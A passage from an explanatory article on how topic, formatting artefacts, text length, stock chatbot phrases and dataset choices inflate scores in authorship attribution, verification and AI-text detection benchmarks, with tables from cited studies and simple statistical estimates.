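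The predictions come from the simple model above. For the plain support vector machine, accuracies of 98.9% and 67.4% correspond to separations of 4.6 and 0.9. These are a + t and a − t, so a is 2.7 and t is 1.8. With a alone, it should get 91.5% right in a fandom that is new to both authors. With masking, t falls to 0.6 and a rises to 3.2. The model gives no prediction for naive Bayes, because a perfect score doesn't correspond to any finite separation.

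The predictions are close to the measured accuracies, but the comparison is rough. For the test on a new fandom, Bischoff and colleagues trained the programs on texts by both authors in each of two other fandoms, which made the programs less likely to rely on fandom. This also explains how naive Bayes can reach 91.7% on that test. A program can do well on unseen topics because its training data were balanced, but the same program may fail if it is trained on authors who each keep to one subject.

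A little variety in the training data can help. In another experiment, each author's training data had 600 extracts from one fandom and ten from the other. After the swap, the support vector machine was 83.9% accurate, while naive Bayes was still only 51.5% accurate.

### Different authors in one conversation

Verification needs a different control, because a model can judge whether two texts share an author by whether they share a topic. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) varied only the pairs by different authors. They paired each post from 100 subreddits (Reddit's topical forums) with a post by someone else, drawn from anywhere in the data, from the same subreddit or from the same conversation. They trained a RoBERTa model on each of these three versions, tested every model on all three, and measured performance by AUC.

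| Different-author pairs in training | Tested on pairs from anywhere | Tested on same subreddit | Tested on same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From anywhere | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| From the same subreddit | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| From the same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The model without topic control is well ahead in the first test but far behind in the last. The performance of the model trained on conversations hardly changes across the tests.

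We can estimate how much topic alone would achieve. Imagine a program that recognises whether two posts come from the same subreddit and knows nothing else. If this is true of a share p of same-author pairs and a share q of different-author pairs, its AUC is

½ + (p − q)/2.

In the first test, the two texts come from the same subreddit in 55% of same-author pairs and 2% of different-author pairs. A program that checked only whether the subreddits matched would therefore have an AUC of about 0.77, almost as high as the 0.79 of the model without topic control.

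In the conversation test, all the different-author pairs share a subreddit, but only 55% of the same-author pairs do. A program that labeled pairs "same author" whenever they shared a subreddit would have an AUC of 0.28, well below guessing. Because similar topics tend to suggest the wrong answer in this test, the first model's AUC of 0.58 probably understates what it has learned about style. A neutral test would need the same proportion of same-topic pairs in both classes.

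*STEB* finds a similar reversal among ready-made style embeddings. One of its tests uses data from PAN's contests of 2022 to 2026 on finding where the author changes within a document, divided into three levels according to how much topic helps. These are the AUCs of five embeddings:

| Embedding | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR | 0.889 | 0.734 | 0.560 |
| STAR | 0.884 | 0.760 | 0.583 |
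| LUAR | 0.866 | 0.759 | 0.612 |
| CISR | 0.794 | 0.707 | 0.656 |
| StyleDistance | 0.755 | 0.692 | 0.622 |

On the hard pairs, where topic gives no clue, the embeddings rank in nearly the reverse of their order on the easy pairs. CISR, the embedding by Wegmann and colleagues, ranks first. StyleDistance was also trained to separate style from content, using artificial examples. Even CISR's score of 0.656 is weak, equivalent to a separation of about 0.6, so much of these embeddings' performance on easy pairs probably comes from topic.

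### Domains and generators in AI-text detection

Researchers who study AI-text detection usually speak of domains, such as news or student essays, which combine topic, genre and source. A detector can learn what separates human from machine texts in one domain and fail in another. It can also learn patterns typical of one generator, the language model that wrote the machine texts.

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained four kinds of classifier on 30 measurable features, such as variation in sentence length. They used collections from two 2025 contests, PAN and COLING. The PAN collection contains essays, news and fiction, while the COLING collection covers a wider range that includes Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. The table gives F1 scores as percentages. The last row shows the calculated score for a program that labels every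 text machine-written.

| Classifier | Trained and tested on PAN | Trained on PAN, tested on COLING | Trained and tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |
| Flag everything | 78 | 77 | 77 | 78 |

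The ranking of classifiers changes with the test. Of those trained on COLING, logistic regression is the worst on COLING itself and the best on PAN. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, nearly ties for first on PAN but scores 30 points lower on COLING.

Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's greater variety may produce detectors that transfer better. The last row makes this doubtful. Around 63% of the texts in their COLING test are machine-written, so a detector that flagged every text would have a precision of 0.63, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.77. None of the detectors trained on PAN beats that F1 on COLING. The random forest trained on COLING beats it by only three points on COLING itself, where it wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, or 74%. Its nearly equal score on PAN may mean only that it flags most texts there too.

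A measurement error may also explain part of the drop from PAN to COLING. The PAN detector's most important feature is the diversity of parts of speech, which Pudasaini and colleagues define as an entropy. It averages about 2.3 in the PAN texts and 12 in the COLING texts. An entropy of 12 bits would require more than 4,000 grammatical categories, so the researchers probably calculated the feature differently for the two collections. The COLING detector's most important feature is the number of paragraphs, which is a matter of formatting.

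They then tested the best detector from each collection on machine texts by three newer models. The PAN detector missed 23% of the texts by GPT-5.2 and 0.4% of those by Gemini 3 Pro, while the COLING detector missed 3% and 18%, respectively. Which detector ranks first could therefore depend on which of these two generators a benchmark uses. However, the test included no human texts, so a low miss rate could come from a detector that also flags most human writing.

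AUC avoids the problem of detectors that flag too much, and it also changes with the domain. Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *C-ReD*, tested 14 ready-made detectors on Chinese texts from five domains, each with machine texts by the same nine language models. Here are five of them:

| Detector | Film reviews | Exam essays | Questions and answers | News | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
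| Log-likelihood | 0.834 | 0.843 | 0.934 | 0.737 | 0.733 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.700 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.763 | 0.713 |
| Radar | 0.829 | 0.634 | 0.761 | 0.464 | 0.517 |
| ReMoDetect | 0.973 | 0.873 | 0.976 | 0.865 | 0.913 |
| LAPD | 0.886 | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.941 | 0.915 |

Radar scores 13 points higher than Fast-DetectGPT on film reviews but 30 points lower on news. ReMoDetect is clearly best on film reviews, and LAPD is clearly best on exam essays and news. Length may partly explain these differences, since the film reviews have at most 200 words and the news articles up to 800. Gehring and Paaßen also found that Fast-DetectGPT did poorly on short texts.

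Detectors trained on one domain perform unevenly on others, even when the same language model generated all the AI texts. When Qing and colleagues trained detectors on texts from a single model, the detectors trained on questions and answers often transferred better than those trained on film reviews. In *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), another Chinese benchmark, a detector trained on questions and answers transferred less well than one trained on news. It averaged 79.9% accuracy on the other domains, compared with 87.5% for the news detector, and got only 61.8% on legal texts. Transfer also depends on direction. Detectors trained on other domains averaged 78.2% on literature, while one trained on literature averaged 85.4% on the other domains.

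Some detectors lose much less performance than others when tested on a different collection of texts. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a random forest trained on one English collection had an AUC of 0.634 on a second, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa had 0.966. The machine texts came from ChatGPT and Mistral-7B, so the generator may have changed along with the collection.

Two other studies separate these changes. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) varies the prompt, the generator and the dataset one at a time. For example, it tests a detector trained on one model's abstracts on abstracts by other models, and separately on news or reviews by the same model. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) covers ten domains and 30 generators from seven families. Its tests leave out a domain,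 a family of generators or both, so they can show whether a detector that handles each change separately also handles both together.

### When topic is legitimate evidence

Someone looking for the owner of an anonymous account can reasonably use the fact that it discusses antique clocks every day. Topic may also help in *STEB*'s search task, in which a program has to find other texts by the same author in a large collection. Each search is scored as one divided by the position of the first correct result, and the scores are then averaged. LUAR scores 0.78, while CISR, the leader on hard pairs, scores 0.46. LUAR's developers designed it for this kind of search, so topic probably explains only part of its lead.

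How much weight a program should give to topic depends on how often writers change topic. In the experiment by Bischoff and colleagues, naive Bayes was 2.8 points better than the masked program on the usual fandoms and 45.5 points worse after the swap. In a mixture of these two cases, naive Bayes would be the better choice only if at least 94% of the disputed texts kept to the author's usual fandom.

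The way investigators choose suspects also affects how accurate an attribution program will be. If the police suspect five people because they all know about the subject of a threatening letter, that subject cannot help the program tell which of them wrote it. The program must then rely on writing style alone, even if its benchmark score came from both style and topic.

A benchmark that removes every difference in genre and register may also remove much of what makes authors recognisable. According to Wang, the linguist Jack Grieve accepts that authorship analysis works but argues that it detects small differences in register. Grieve compared two columnists at the same newspaper. One tended to narrate past events and the other to explain, and this accounted for much of the difference in how they used common words.

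Other evidence suggests that some writing habits don't depend on the subject. When Mikros and Argiri kept only 22 measures that did not vary with topic, a program could no longer distinguish texts about culture from texts about politics, but it still identified the right journalist 93% of the time, compared with 96% before the other measures were removed. The study covered two writers in a single genre, so it doesn't contradict Grieve, whose columnists also shared a genre.

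A better test is to follow the same people across registers, but the results so far conflict. The 21 students were still identifiable 82% of the time in a genre missing from the training data. Wang also cites an experiment with nine authors who wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese. Programs could tell these authors apart within either form, but those trained on the classical texts did little better than guessing on the vernacular ones.

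## Accidental traces in the data that give away the answer

An artefact is an accidental trace, left by whoever collected, converted or generated the texts, that gives away the label. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found one in scientific abstracts from SemEval-2024, a contest that included AI-text detection. The human abstracts had kept the line wrapping and spacing of their source files, and all of them contained a double space, compared with only 2% of the machine-written abstracts. A rule that checks only for a double space, and labels any text that has one as human, is therefore 99% accurate.

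Artefacts, unlike topics, can change when someone collects the same texts again by another route. For example, double spaces might disappear.

Some clues pass this test but don't carry over to other data. In two other benchmarks that Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined, ChatGPT's abstracts differed from human ones in average word length. Reformatting can't remove that difference, so it is legitimate evidence about ChatGPT's abstracts, but it may be useless for detecting text from a different model or prompt.

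### A crude verifier that matched the best entries

*Bias Analysis and Mitigation in the Evaluation of Authorship Verification* (Bevendorff, Stein and colleagues, 2019) describes a verifier called "Basic and Fairly Flawed". It counts runs of three characters in two texts and compares the counts using six standard measures, including cosine similarity and Kullback–Leibler divergence. It also measures the difference in average sentence length. An off-the-shelf classifier then predicts from these seven numbers whether the texts have the same author.

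They tested the crude verifier on data from PAN's 2014 and 2015 contests, which had 31 entries. It got 76.8% of cases right on the 2015 data, which came from stage plays. The winner, a neural network, had scored 75.7%, though its higher AUC would have kept it in first place overall. The crude verifier would have come third on the 2014 novels and first on the 2014 essays. Part of this success came from picking the best of four classifiers after seeing the test scores, which no contestant could do. The other three got between 66% and 70% on the 2015 data.

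On other verification problems, the program had little success. To find out why, Bevendorff and colleagues removed the seven measures one at a time. Dropping cosine similarity with TF-IDF weights cost 19 points, by far the largest loss. TF-IDF gives each run of characters in a text the weight

count × log(N / n),

where N is the number of texts in a collection and n is the number that contain the run. In a collection of 1,000 texts, a run that occurs in ten of them, such as part of a character's name, gets a weight of 4.6 per occurrence. A run that occurs in half of them gets 0.69. Cosine similarity multiplies the weights from the two texts, so a shared rare run counts about 44 times as much as a shared common one.

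The verifier had taken N and n from the test data, so the weights reflected which runs appeared in only a few test texts, often from the same play. Bevendorff and colleagues replaced these figures with ones from the Brown Corpus, a general collection of American English. They also turned off a step that rescaled each measure so that its lowest value in the dataset became 0 and its highest 1.

| Source of N and n | With rescaling | Without rescaling |
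|---|---|---|
| Test data | 76.8% | 62.2% |
| Brown Corpus | 59.8% | 59.0% |

In the two-curve model, the fall from 76.8% to 59.8% means that the separation shrinks from about 1.5 to 0.5. Rescaling adds almost 15 points with weights from the test data and less than one with weights from the Brown Corpus. A likely reason is that the 100 training cases and 500 test cases produced different weights, which shifted the similarity scores relative to the thresholds the classifier had learned. Rescaling would have corrected this shift, which doesn't occur with the Brown Corpus weights because they are the same for both sets.

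### Six sources of bias

Bevendorff and colleagues list six sources of bias and argue that they made each other worse. Two of them are the steps just described, taking word or character statistics from the test collection and rescaling measures to fit it. Machine-learning researchers do both out of habit, but an investigator with a single disputed letter can't, because there is no collection to use.

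The plain-text files also differed in ways that had little to do with the authors, such as several encodings of quotation marks and dashes, curly braces in place of parentheses, and varying indentation. Converters and transcribers had probably introduced these differences, but a program that counts character sequences treats them as part of an author's style.

The contests also used texts by very few authors. PAN's organisers built the hundreds of cases in the 2015 data from 15 plays by six authors by cutting long works into pieces, pairing the pieces in many ways, and reusing the same texts in different-author cases. Accuracy measured on six playwrights is weak evidence of accuracy on others, however many cases there are.

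This reuse led to accidental overlap between texts. Two extracts from the same play share speaker names, and the fan fiction in the 2014 data repeated passages from the original books.

The last source of bias is the test procedure, which let a program read all the test cases before answering any of them, whereas a forensic linguist gets one case at a time. Bevendorff and colleagues recommended that verifiers process each case separately, which would also have ruled out weights taken from the test data. The rules of PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) now require separate processing.

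### A cleaned corpus

Bevendorff and colleagues then built a corpus of 274 cases from adventure and science-fiction books on Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright works. Within each genre and period, every author appears in only one case. The two texts in a same-author case come from different books and, where possible, from different series. The researchers deleted chapter titles, footnotes and obvious quotations, replaced special characters with one standard set, and reduced every line break or run of spaces to a single space.

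As a check, they trained a classifier that used only the suspicious TF-IDF similarity. It got 74% of cases right on the 2015 data and 57% on the new corpus. The new corpus has far fewer cases, so the 57% has a margin of error of about six points, but chance is unlikely to explain a 17-point gap. Its texts are also nearly eight times as long as those in the 2015 test set, which should have made the task easier. The check doesn't show how much of the drop came from the cleaning and how much from the change from plays to novels.

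*A Step Towards Interpretable Authorship Verification* (2020) adopts part of this design. In its four corpora, each known author has exactly one same-author case and one different-author case. Names remained a problem in PAN's later, much larger dataset. In *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups* (2021), Brad, Manolache and colleagues found that BERT-like verifiers relied on names of people and places. Versions trained without names scored higher, including on a new set of Reddit posts.

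### Line breaks in AI-text benchmarks

The human texts in a benchmark usually come from web pages or converted files, while a language model's output arrives as clean text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy measured the effect of this difference in ten collections of scientific writing from six benchmarks. They trained a simple classifier on 27 surface features, such as text length and the rates of commas, digits and line breaks, but not on the words themselves. They then removed the differences in spacing, quotation marks and dashes and trained it again.

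In three collections of preprint abstracts, line wrapping was a clue to whether a human or a machine wrote the text. The table gives macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the human and machine classes) and includes two fine-tuned neural detectors.

| Abstracts from | Surface features | Surface features, formatting removed | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
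| SemEval-2024 | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING-2025 | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

RoBERTa and DeBERTa are closely related models, yet RoBERTa leads by 27 points on average. When splitting text into tokens, RoBERTa keeps line breaks and DeBERTa discards them, so only RoBERTa can use them as a clue. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy removed the formatting before training, RoBERTa lost 22.5 points on these collections. DeBERTa's scores should stay the same, because it never had access to the line breaks. If they do, RoBERTa's lead shrinks to about five points, which means most of the original lead came from how the files were formatted.

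RoBERTa's near-perfect scores didn't transfer to four benchmarks without the formatting clue. The versions trained on the original abstracts scored 0.333 there, which is what a program gets by giving the same answer every time. Removing the formatting before training raised the average to 0.652.

Cleaning can also miss traces or remove real differences in style. The COLING-2025 collection no longer has the difference in double spaces, but 91% of its human abstracts still contain line breaks, compared with 26% of the machine ones. For their Chinese benchmark, Qing and colleagues went further and turned every text into a single plain paragraph. They also restored missing punctuation in people's film reviews and answers. That makes the two classes look more alike, but some writers habitually leave out punctuation, and a detector can no longer learn from that habit.

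### Stock phrases in DetectRL

Some traces come from the language model itself. A chatbot asked for an abstract may begin with a line such as "Here is the abstract." The model did write that line, but anyone passing the text off as their own would delete it.

Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, searched for such phrases in DetectRL, a benchmark with 56,000 machine-written entries from four models. They looked for announcements, refusals to do the task, words repeated from the prompt, and stray markers from the chat format. Their search patterns matched 98.5% of the entries by Claude-instant, an early Anthropic model, mostly because of opening phrases. The last column of the table shows how accurate a program would be if it searched only for these phrases, assuming equal numbers of human and machine texts and no matches among the human ones.

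| Model | Matching entries | Share | Accuracy from phrases alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 287 | 2% | 51% |
| Llama 2 | 1,990 | 14% | 57% |
| PaLM | 4,252 | 30% | 65% |
| Claude-instant | 13,796 | 98.5% | 99% |

The phrase search did not examine Claude's or ChatGPT's prose, but a reader comparing these accuracies might conclude that Claude's was the easiest to recognise and ChatGPT's the hardest. Some matches may be false alarms, especially for broad patterns such as the word "abstract".

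To clean the data, Dingfelder and Riess deleted refusals entirely. In other entries, they removed the sentence containing a stock phrase, up to the next full stop, question mark or colon. They then looked for entries that had lost too much or too little, based on a length very different from the matching human text or a high machine score from a detector trained on the uncleaned data. A language model repaired these entries, with instructions to remove only the stock phrases.

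One RoBERTa detector was trained on the original Claude data and another on the cleaned version. The first was 99.9% accurate on ordinary test texts. But when the words "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title:" were put in front of 560 human texts, it classified only 12.1% of them as human, while the second classified 97.1% as human.

This shows that the first detector had learned the phrase. Its answers may still have been reasonable, since a teacher who found that phrase at the top of an essay would also suspect a chatbot. A detector's reliance on the phrase becomes a problem when the phrase is missing.

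Dingfelder and Riess tested for that as well. They trained detectors on Claude's scientific abstracts, with and without cleaning, and tested them on text from other domains and models. The detector trained on the original abstracts had an AUC of 0.878 whether or not the test texts had been cleaned. The one trained on cleaned abstracts scored 0.846 and 0.854 on the two versions of the test texts. The stock phrases evidently did not stop the first detector from learning other differences, unlike the line breaks in Voznyuk and Grabovoy's experiment. Dingfelder and Riess left a full re-run of DetectRL for later work, so nobody yet knows whether cleaning would change its ranking of detectors.

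### When one class is longer

Text length can itself reveal whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In HC3, a collection of questions with answers by people and by ChatGPT, the median machine answer has 1,012 characters and the median human answer 422. In the M4 collection, the human texts are longer, with a median of 1,697 characters against 1,454 for the machine texts, according to figures in Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024), *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* A detector that learned from HC3 to label longer texts as machine-written would be wrong more often than right on M4.

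Suppose AI and human texts differ by 1 standard deviation in style, AI texts are longer by 1.5 standard deviations, and the two clues are independent. The best detector weights each clue by its separation, for a total separation of √(1² + 1.5²), or 1.8, and an accuracy of 82%. If the same detector is tested on AI and human texts of matched lengths, its length score adds only noise. The separation falls to 1/1.8, or 0.55, and accuracy falls to 61%, even with the best threshold. A detector trained on matched lengths would get 69%. If human texts were instead longer by the same margin in the test, the first detector would be right only 36% of the time.

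Detectors can misclassify texts when the AI texts in their training data are longer than the human texts. For *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), researchers trained one detector on ChatGPT texts with a requested length and another on ChatGPT texts without one, which were much longer than the human texts. The second detector tended to classify short ChatGPT texts as human. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey, describes the opposite error, in which such detectors flag long human texts as AI-generated.

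Errors on short texts don't always come from a detector learning that short texts are machine-written. In the experiments by Pudasaini and colleagues, the machine texts that a detector missed averaged 177 words, compared with 243 for those it caught. A rule that short texts are machine-written would have caught the missed texts, so too little evidence is a better explanation for those errors. The human texts it wrongly flagged were also short, averaging 221 words compared with 421 for those it recognised, and those errors would fit the rule.

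Matching the lengths of human and machine texts removes length as a clue but may leave another. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) cuts each human text and its machine counterpart to the same number of tokens. The shorter text keeps its natural ending, while the longer one can break off mid-sentence. If the machine texts are usually longer, an unfinished sentence becomes a sign of machine authorship.

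*Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a PAN contest in which programs had to pick the human text from a pair. The organisers cut the texts in each pair to similar word counts and tried to keep sentences whole. To check the data, they also entered a program that used only the number of characters. It had an AUC of 0.60 and scored higher overall than ten of the 30 submissions. Some of the remaining difference in length may have come from the words themselves, because two texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of characters.

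Matching the training data also doesn't remove the need for a suitable threshold. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that length-matched training cut a Kazakh detector's false-positive rate on 50-word texts from 26.9% to 13.2%. Setting a separate threshold for that length lowered it to 1.5%, even without matched training.

### A benchmark with matched lengths

*Detecting the Machine*, the March 2026 comparison, trained detectors on one English collection and tested them on another, using HC3 and ELI5. ELI5 is a set of Reddit explanations, to which the researchers added answers by Mistral-7B. They matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count. These are the AUCs of four detectors, including XGBoost, which used more than 60 measures of style.

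| Detector | Trained and tested on HC3 | Trained on HC3, tested on ELI5 | Trained on ELI5, tested on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.9996 | 0.863 | 0.904 |
| Convolutional network | 0.9995 | 0.830 | 0.843 |
| RoBERTa | 0.9994 | 0.974 | 0.966 |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.889 |

On HC3, the top three detectors scored within 0.0002 of each other. On the other collection, RoBERTa led XGBoost by 11 points and the convolutional network by 14. RoBERTa's threshold transferred less well than its ranking of texts, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 80%. Length matching therefore didn't make the detectors transferable.

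The length matching may have been incomplete. It removed only about 1% of the HC3 texts, which is surprising if ChatGPT's answers are typically more than twice as long as people's. Pairs within 20% of each other in length should then be hard to find for much of the collection. The program may have used some machine answers more than once, or the one human answer it kept for each question may have been longer than average.

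### Cheap tests for artefacts

Anyone with the data can run a few tests before trusting a benchmark. The first three involve training a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, on a deliberately impoverished version of the texts:

- **Length only.** Give the classifier the number of words and the number of characters, since matching one can leave a difference in the other.
- **Punctuation and spacing only.** Delete all letters and digits, then count what is left, including line breaks and double spaces.
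- **Content words only.** Remove punctuation and the few hundred most common words. For verification, compare the remaining words of the two texts.
- **Near-duplicate search.** List the short word sequences in each text. Flag two texts if the sequences they share make up, say, 80% of all the different sequences in the pair.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy ran similar tests. Their formatting test used the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and dashes. Their word test included common words.

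| Collection | Length only (AUC) | Formatting only (AUC) | Words only (macro-F1) | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024 abstracts | 0.50 | 0.997 | 0.88 | 0.01% |
| M4 peer reviews | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.998 | 50% |
| IDMGSP paper introductions | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| CHEAT engineering abstracts | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.99 | under 0.1% |

The SemEval-2024 abstracts pass the length test and the duplicate search perfectly, yet formatting gives away nearly every answer.

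A high score based on words is harder to interpret than one based on formatting, because it could come from topic, leftover chatbot phrases or a real preference for certain words. Someone has to read the words with the largest weights to tell which. A baseline in *SV-Detect* (2026) has a similar mixture of features, including dashes, bold type and length, but also connectives such as "Moreover". It reaches an AUC of 0.88 to 0.91 on DetectRL.

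Duplicate texts can affect scores less than people expect. The M4 benchmark stores each human abstract about five times, once for each language model, so only about 3,000 of its 15,000 human abstracts are distinct. Copies of the same abstract can end up in both the training and test sets. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy kept all copies of a text in the same set, average scores across the ten collections changed by only about half a point. The copies still make the false-positive rate look more precisely measured than it is.

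### Reading the results

A high score from a trivial test is evidence that the data contains a clue detectors could use, but a given detector may not use it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this point about natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on data with known shortcuts still used the full input successfully in many cases where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

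To find out whether a detector uses a clue, researchers have to change the clue without changing the words. Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks, spacing and punctuation style of human ones. As a control, they applied typical machine formatting to the same abstracts. The human formatting reversed 42% to 58% of the correct decisions of a public detector trained on HC3, beyond the control's effect. The average score of Radar, another detector, hardly changed. In the IDMGSP collection, where only machine texts have line breaks, the effect on the HC3 detector was in the opposite direction, which is strong evidence that the line breaks caused it.

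Across the ten collections, the score from the 27 surface features correlated strongly with this detector's reliance on formatting (rank correlation 0.94). The score did not predict how badly newly trained detectors would do on other benchmarks. Ten collections are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a low surface score does not guarantee that a detector will work well on other benchmarks.

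Passing a test for accidental traces rules out only the patterns that the test could have found. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this by hiding a code word in each sentence of a pair, so that the two words together always indicated the answer but neither did alone. A test on either sentence would find nothing, while a program that read both could be right every time. They also found a natural example, in which a model that read only the second sentence of each pair was 70.1% accurate, and adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%.

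Authorship verification is especially vulnerable to this problem. Suppose half of all authors' files have curly quotation marks and half have straight ones, because of the software that converted them. Checking texts one at a time won't reveal the problem, since both kinds of marks are equally common in same-author and different-author pairs. But two texts by one author always match, while texts by different authors match only half the time. If the test set has equal numbers of both kinds of pairs, a program that answers "same author" whenever the quotation marks match is right 75% of the time. A check for punctuation traces in verification data therefore has to compare the two texts in each pair.

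## Why a new dataset tends to favour the method published with it

Stray line breaks and quotation marks usually get into a benchmark by accident. Many benchmarks, however, come from researchers who are also proposing a detector. Gritsai and colleagues noted in 2024 that people who publish a new way of detecting AI text quite often publish a dataset with it and test the method there. In such a comparison, the new method's lead over its rivals is likely to be too large. The argument has four premises:

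1. The developers of the new method choose the data.
2. Choices about data change scores by more than good methods differ.
3. The developers refined their method on similar data and spent less effort on its rivals.
4. Nobody else has results on the new data that could expose a mistake.

If these premises hold, the reported lead will be too large on average, even if everyone is honest.

### How choosing a version creates a lead

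Suppose two methods are equally good on average, but one does better on short texts and the other on slang. The developers of one method could build ten defensible versions of a dataset by varying the minimum text length or the rule for choosing authors. Suppose the difference between the two methods' scores averages zero across these versions, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the developers report the version that suits their method best, its lead will average 1.54 × 2, or about 3 points.

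| Versions tried | Average lead, two equal methods | Chance that a method 2 points worse appears to lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 29% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 58% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 82% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 97% |

Versions of one dataset share many texts, so their results are not independent. If the differences on any two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the average lead with ten versions drops to 3.1 × √0.5, or 2.2 points.

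A team whose method loses may look for faults in the data, fix any it finds and test again, while a team whose method wins has less reason to look. This can favour the team's own method even if the team never compares ten versions and picks one. If a team stops as soon as its method leads, it needs two versions on average, and the lead averages 1.6 points. The published lead would also average 1.6 points if every team built a single dataset but only the teams whose methods won published.

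*Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018) describes this pressure to win. It cites a survey of articles in seven computational-science journals, in which new methods very often came first and no article was negative about the method it proposed. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* that new methods should usually win if a field is making progress, so the survey doesn't show how large the bias is.

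### How much freedom developers have

Ten versions is a realistic number. Many attribution studies use the "top" 10 or 50 authors from one large collection of blogs. Tyo and colleagues found that some researchers choose these authors by number of posts and others by number of words. Some also set a minimum text length or filter out spam, and most don't state their rule. The raw collection also contains about 160,000 exact duplicates, nearly a quarter of its posts. Researchers can therefore rank bloggers in two ways and choose whether to set a minimum length, filter out spam and remove duplicates. These choices give 16 possible versions of the dataset, all of which could be called Blogs50.

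Duplicates can also help some methods more than others. Suppose a tenth of the test posts have an exact copy by the same author in the training data. A program that looks for the most similar training post will get all of these right. If it is 60% accurate on the rest, it will score 64% overall. A program that averages each blogger's word frequencies may gain almost nothing from the copies.

Project Gutenberg offers similar freedom. Tyo and colleagues list earlier studies that took 6, 10, 14 and 20 authors from it.

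Researchers who have no method of their own to promote also have to choose datasets and measures, and *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) notes that they have little concrete guidance on how to do so. Their choices can still produce a misleading ranking, but these researchers have no reason to favour a particular method.

### Whether the data matter more than the method

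In *Developing a Benchmark for Reducing Data Bias in Authorship Attribution*, Murauer and Specht (2021) ran eight attribution programs on seven datasets because, in their words, "only a small fraction of works use more than one dataset", though they give no count. They used two of the datasets for two tests each, one with a new topic and one with a new genre. The table shows F1, averaged over authors, for four of the programs on seven of the nine tests.

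| Test | Character 3-grams | Part-of-speech 3-grams | DT-grams | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 0.703 | 0.614 | 0.534 | 0.659 |
| Film reviews | 0.970 | 0.922 | 0.874 | 0.979 |
| Guardian, new topic | 0.819 | 0.813 | 0.648 | 0.835 |
| Guardian, new genre | 0.534 | 0.547 | 0.305 | 0.450 |
| Student texts, new genre | 0.685 | 0.452 | 0.295 | 0.289 |
| Novels, new language | 0.184 | 0.187 | 0.178 | 0.157 |
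| Reddit, new language | 0.049 | 0.131 | 0.166 | 0.268 |

Character 3-grams score from 0.049 to 0.970. RoBERTa is 40 points behind them on student texts in a new genre and 22 points ahead on Reddit comments in a new language. Over all nine tests, the difference between the two programs has a standard deviation of 16 points, which falls to about 4 points without those two extremes.

Murauer and Specht invented DT-grams, which combine parts of speech with the grammatical links between words, for attribution across languages. They had also collected the Reddit data. On that dataset, DT-grams beat both of the simpler n-gram methods, but they did worse than both on the other eight tests, including the other test across languages. A paper that used only the Reddit data could have presented DT-grams as an improvement on both, but Murauer and Specht published all nine results.

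A dataset's creators can change how far one method leads another by choosing how many training texts to include, though differences between whole datasets may exaggerate how much freedom they have within one. On the news and film-review data, Murauer and Specht found that character 3-grams led RoBERTa by an average of 2 points with all the training texts, and by 20 with only ten per author. Dataset creators could reasonably choose either amount. Murauer and Specht did not try to find the best settings for each program, so more tuning might narrow the larger gap.

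Gritsai and colleagues found equally large swings in AI-text detection. They sampled 1,000 texts from each dataset and tested Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and a multilingual DeBERTa that they fine-tuned separately for each dataset. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Dataset | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 0.931 | 0.972 | 0.998 |
| M4 | 0.871 | 0.881 | 0.987 |
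| GPT-2 outputs | 0.495 | 0.412 | 0.972 |
| DAGPap22 (scientific excerpts) | 0.333 | 0.562 | 0.968 |
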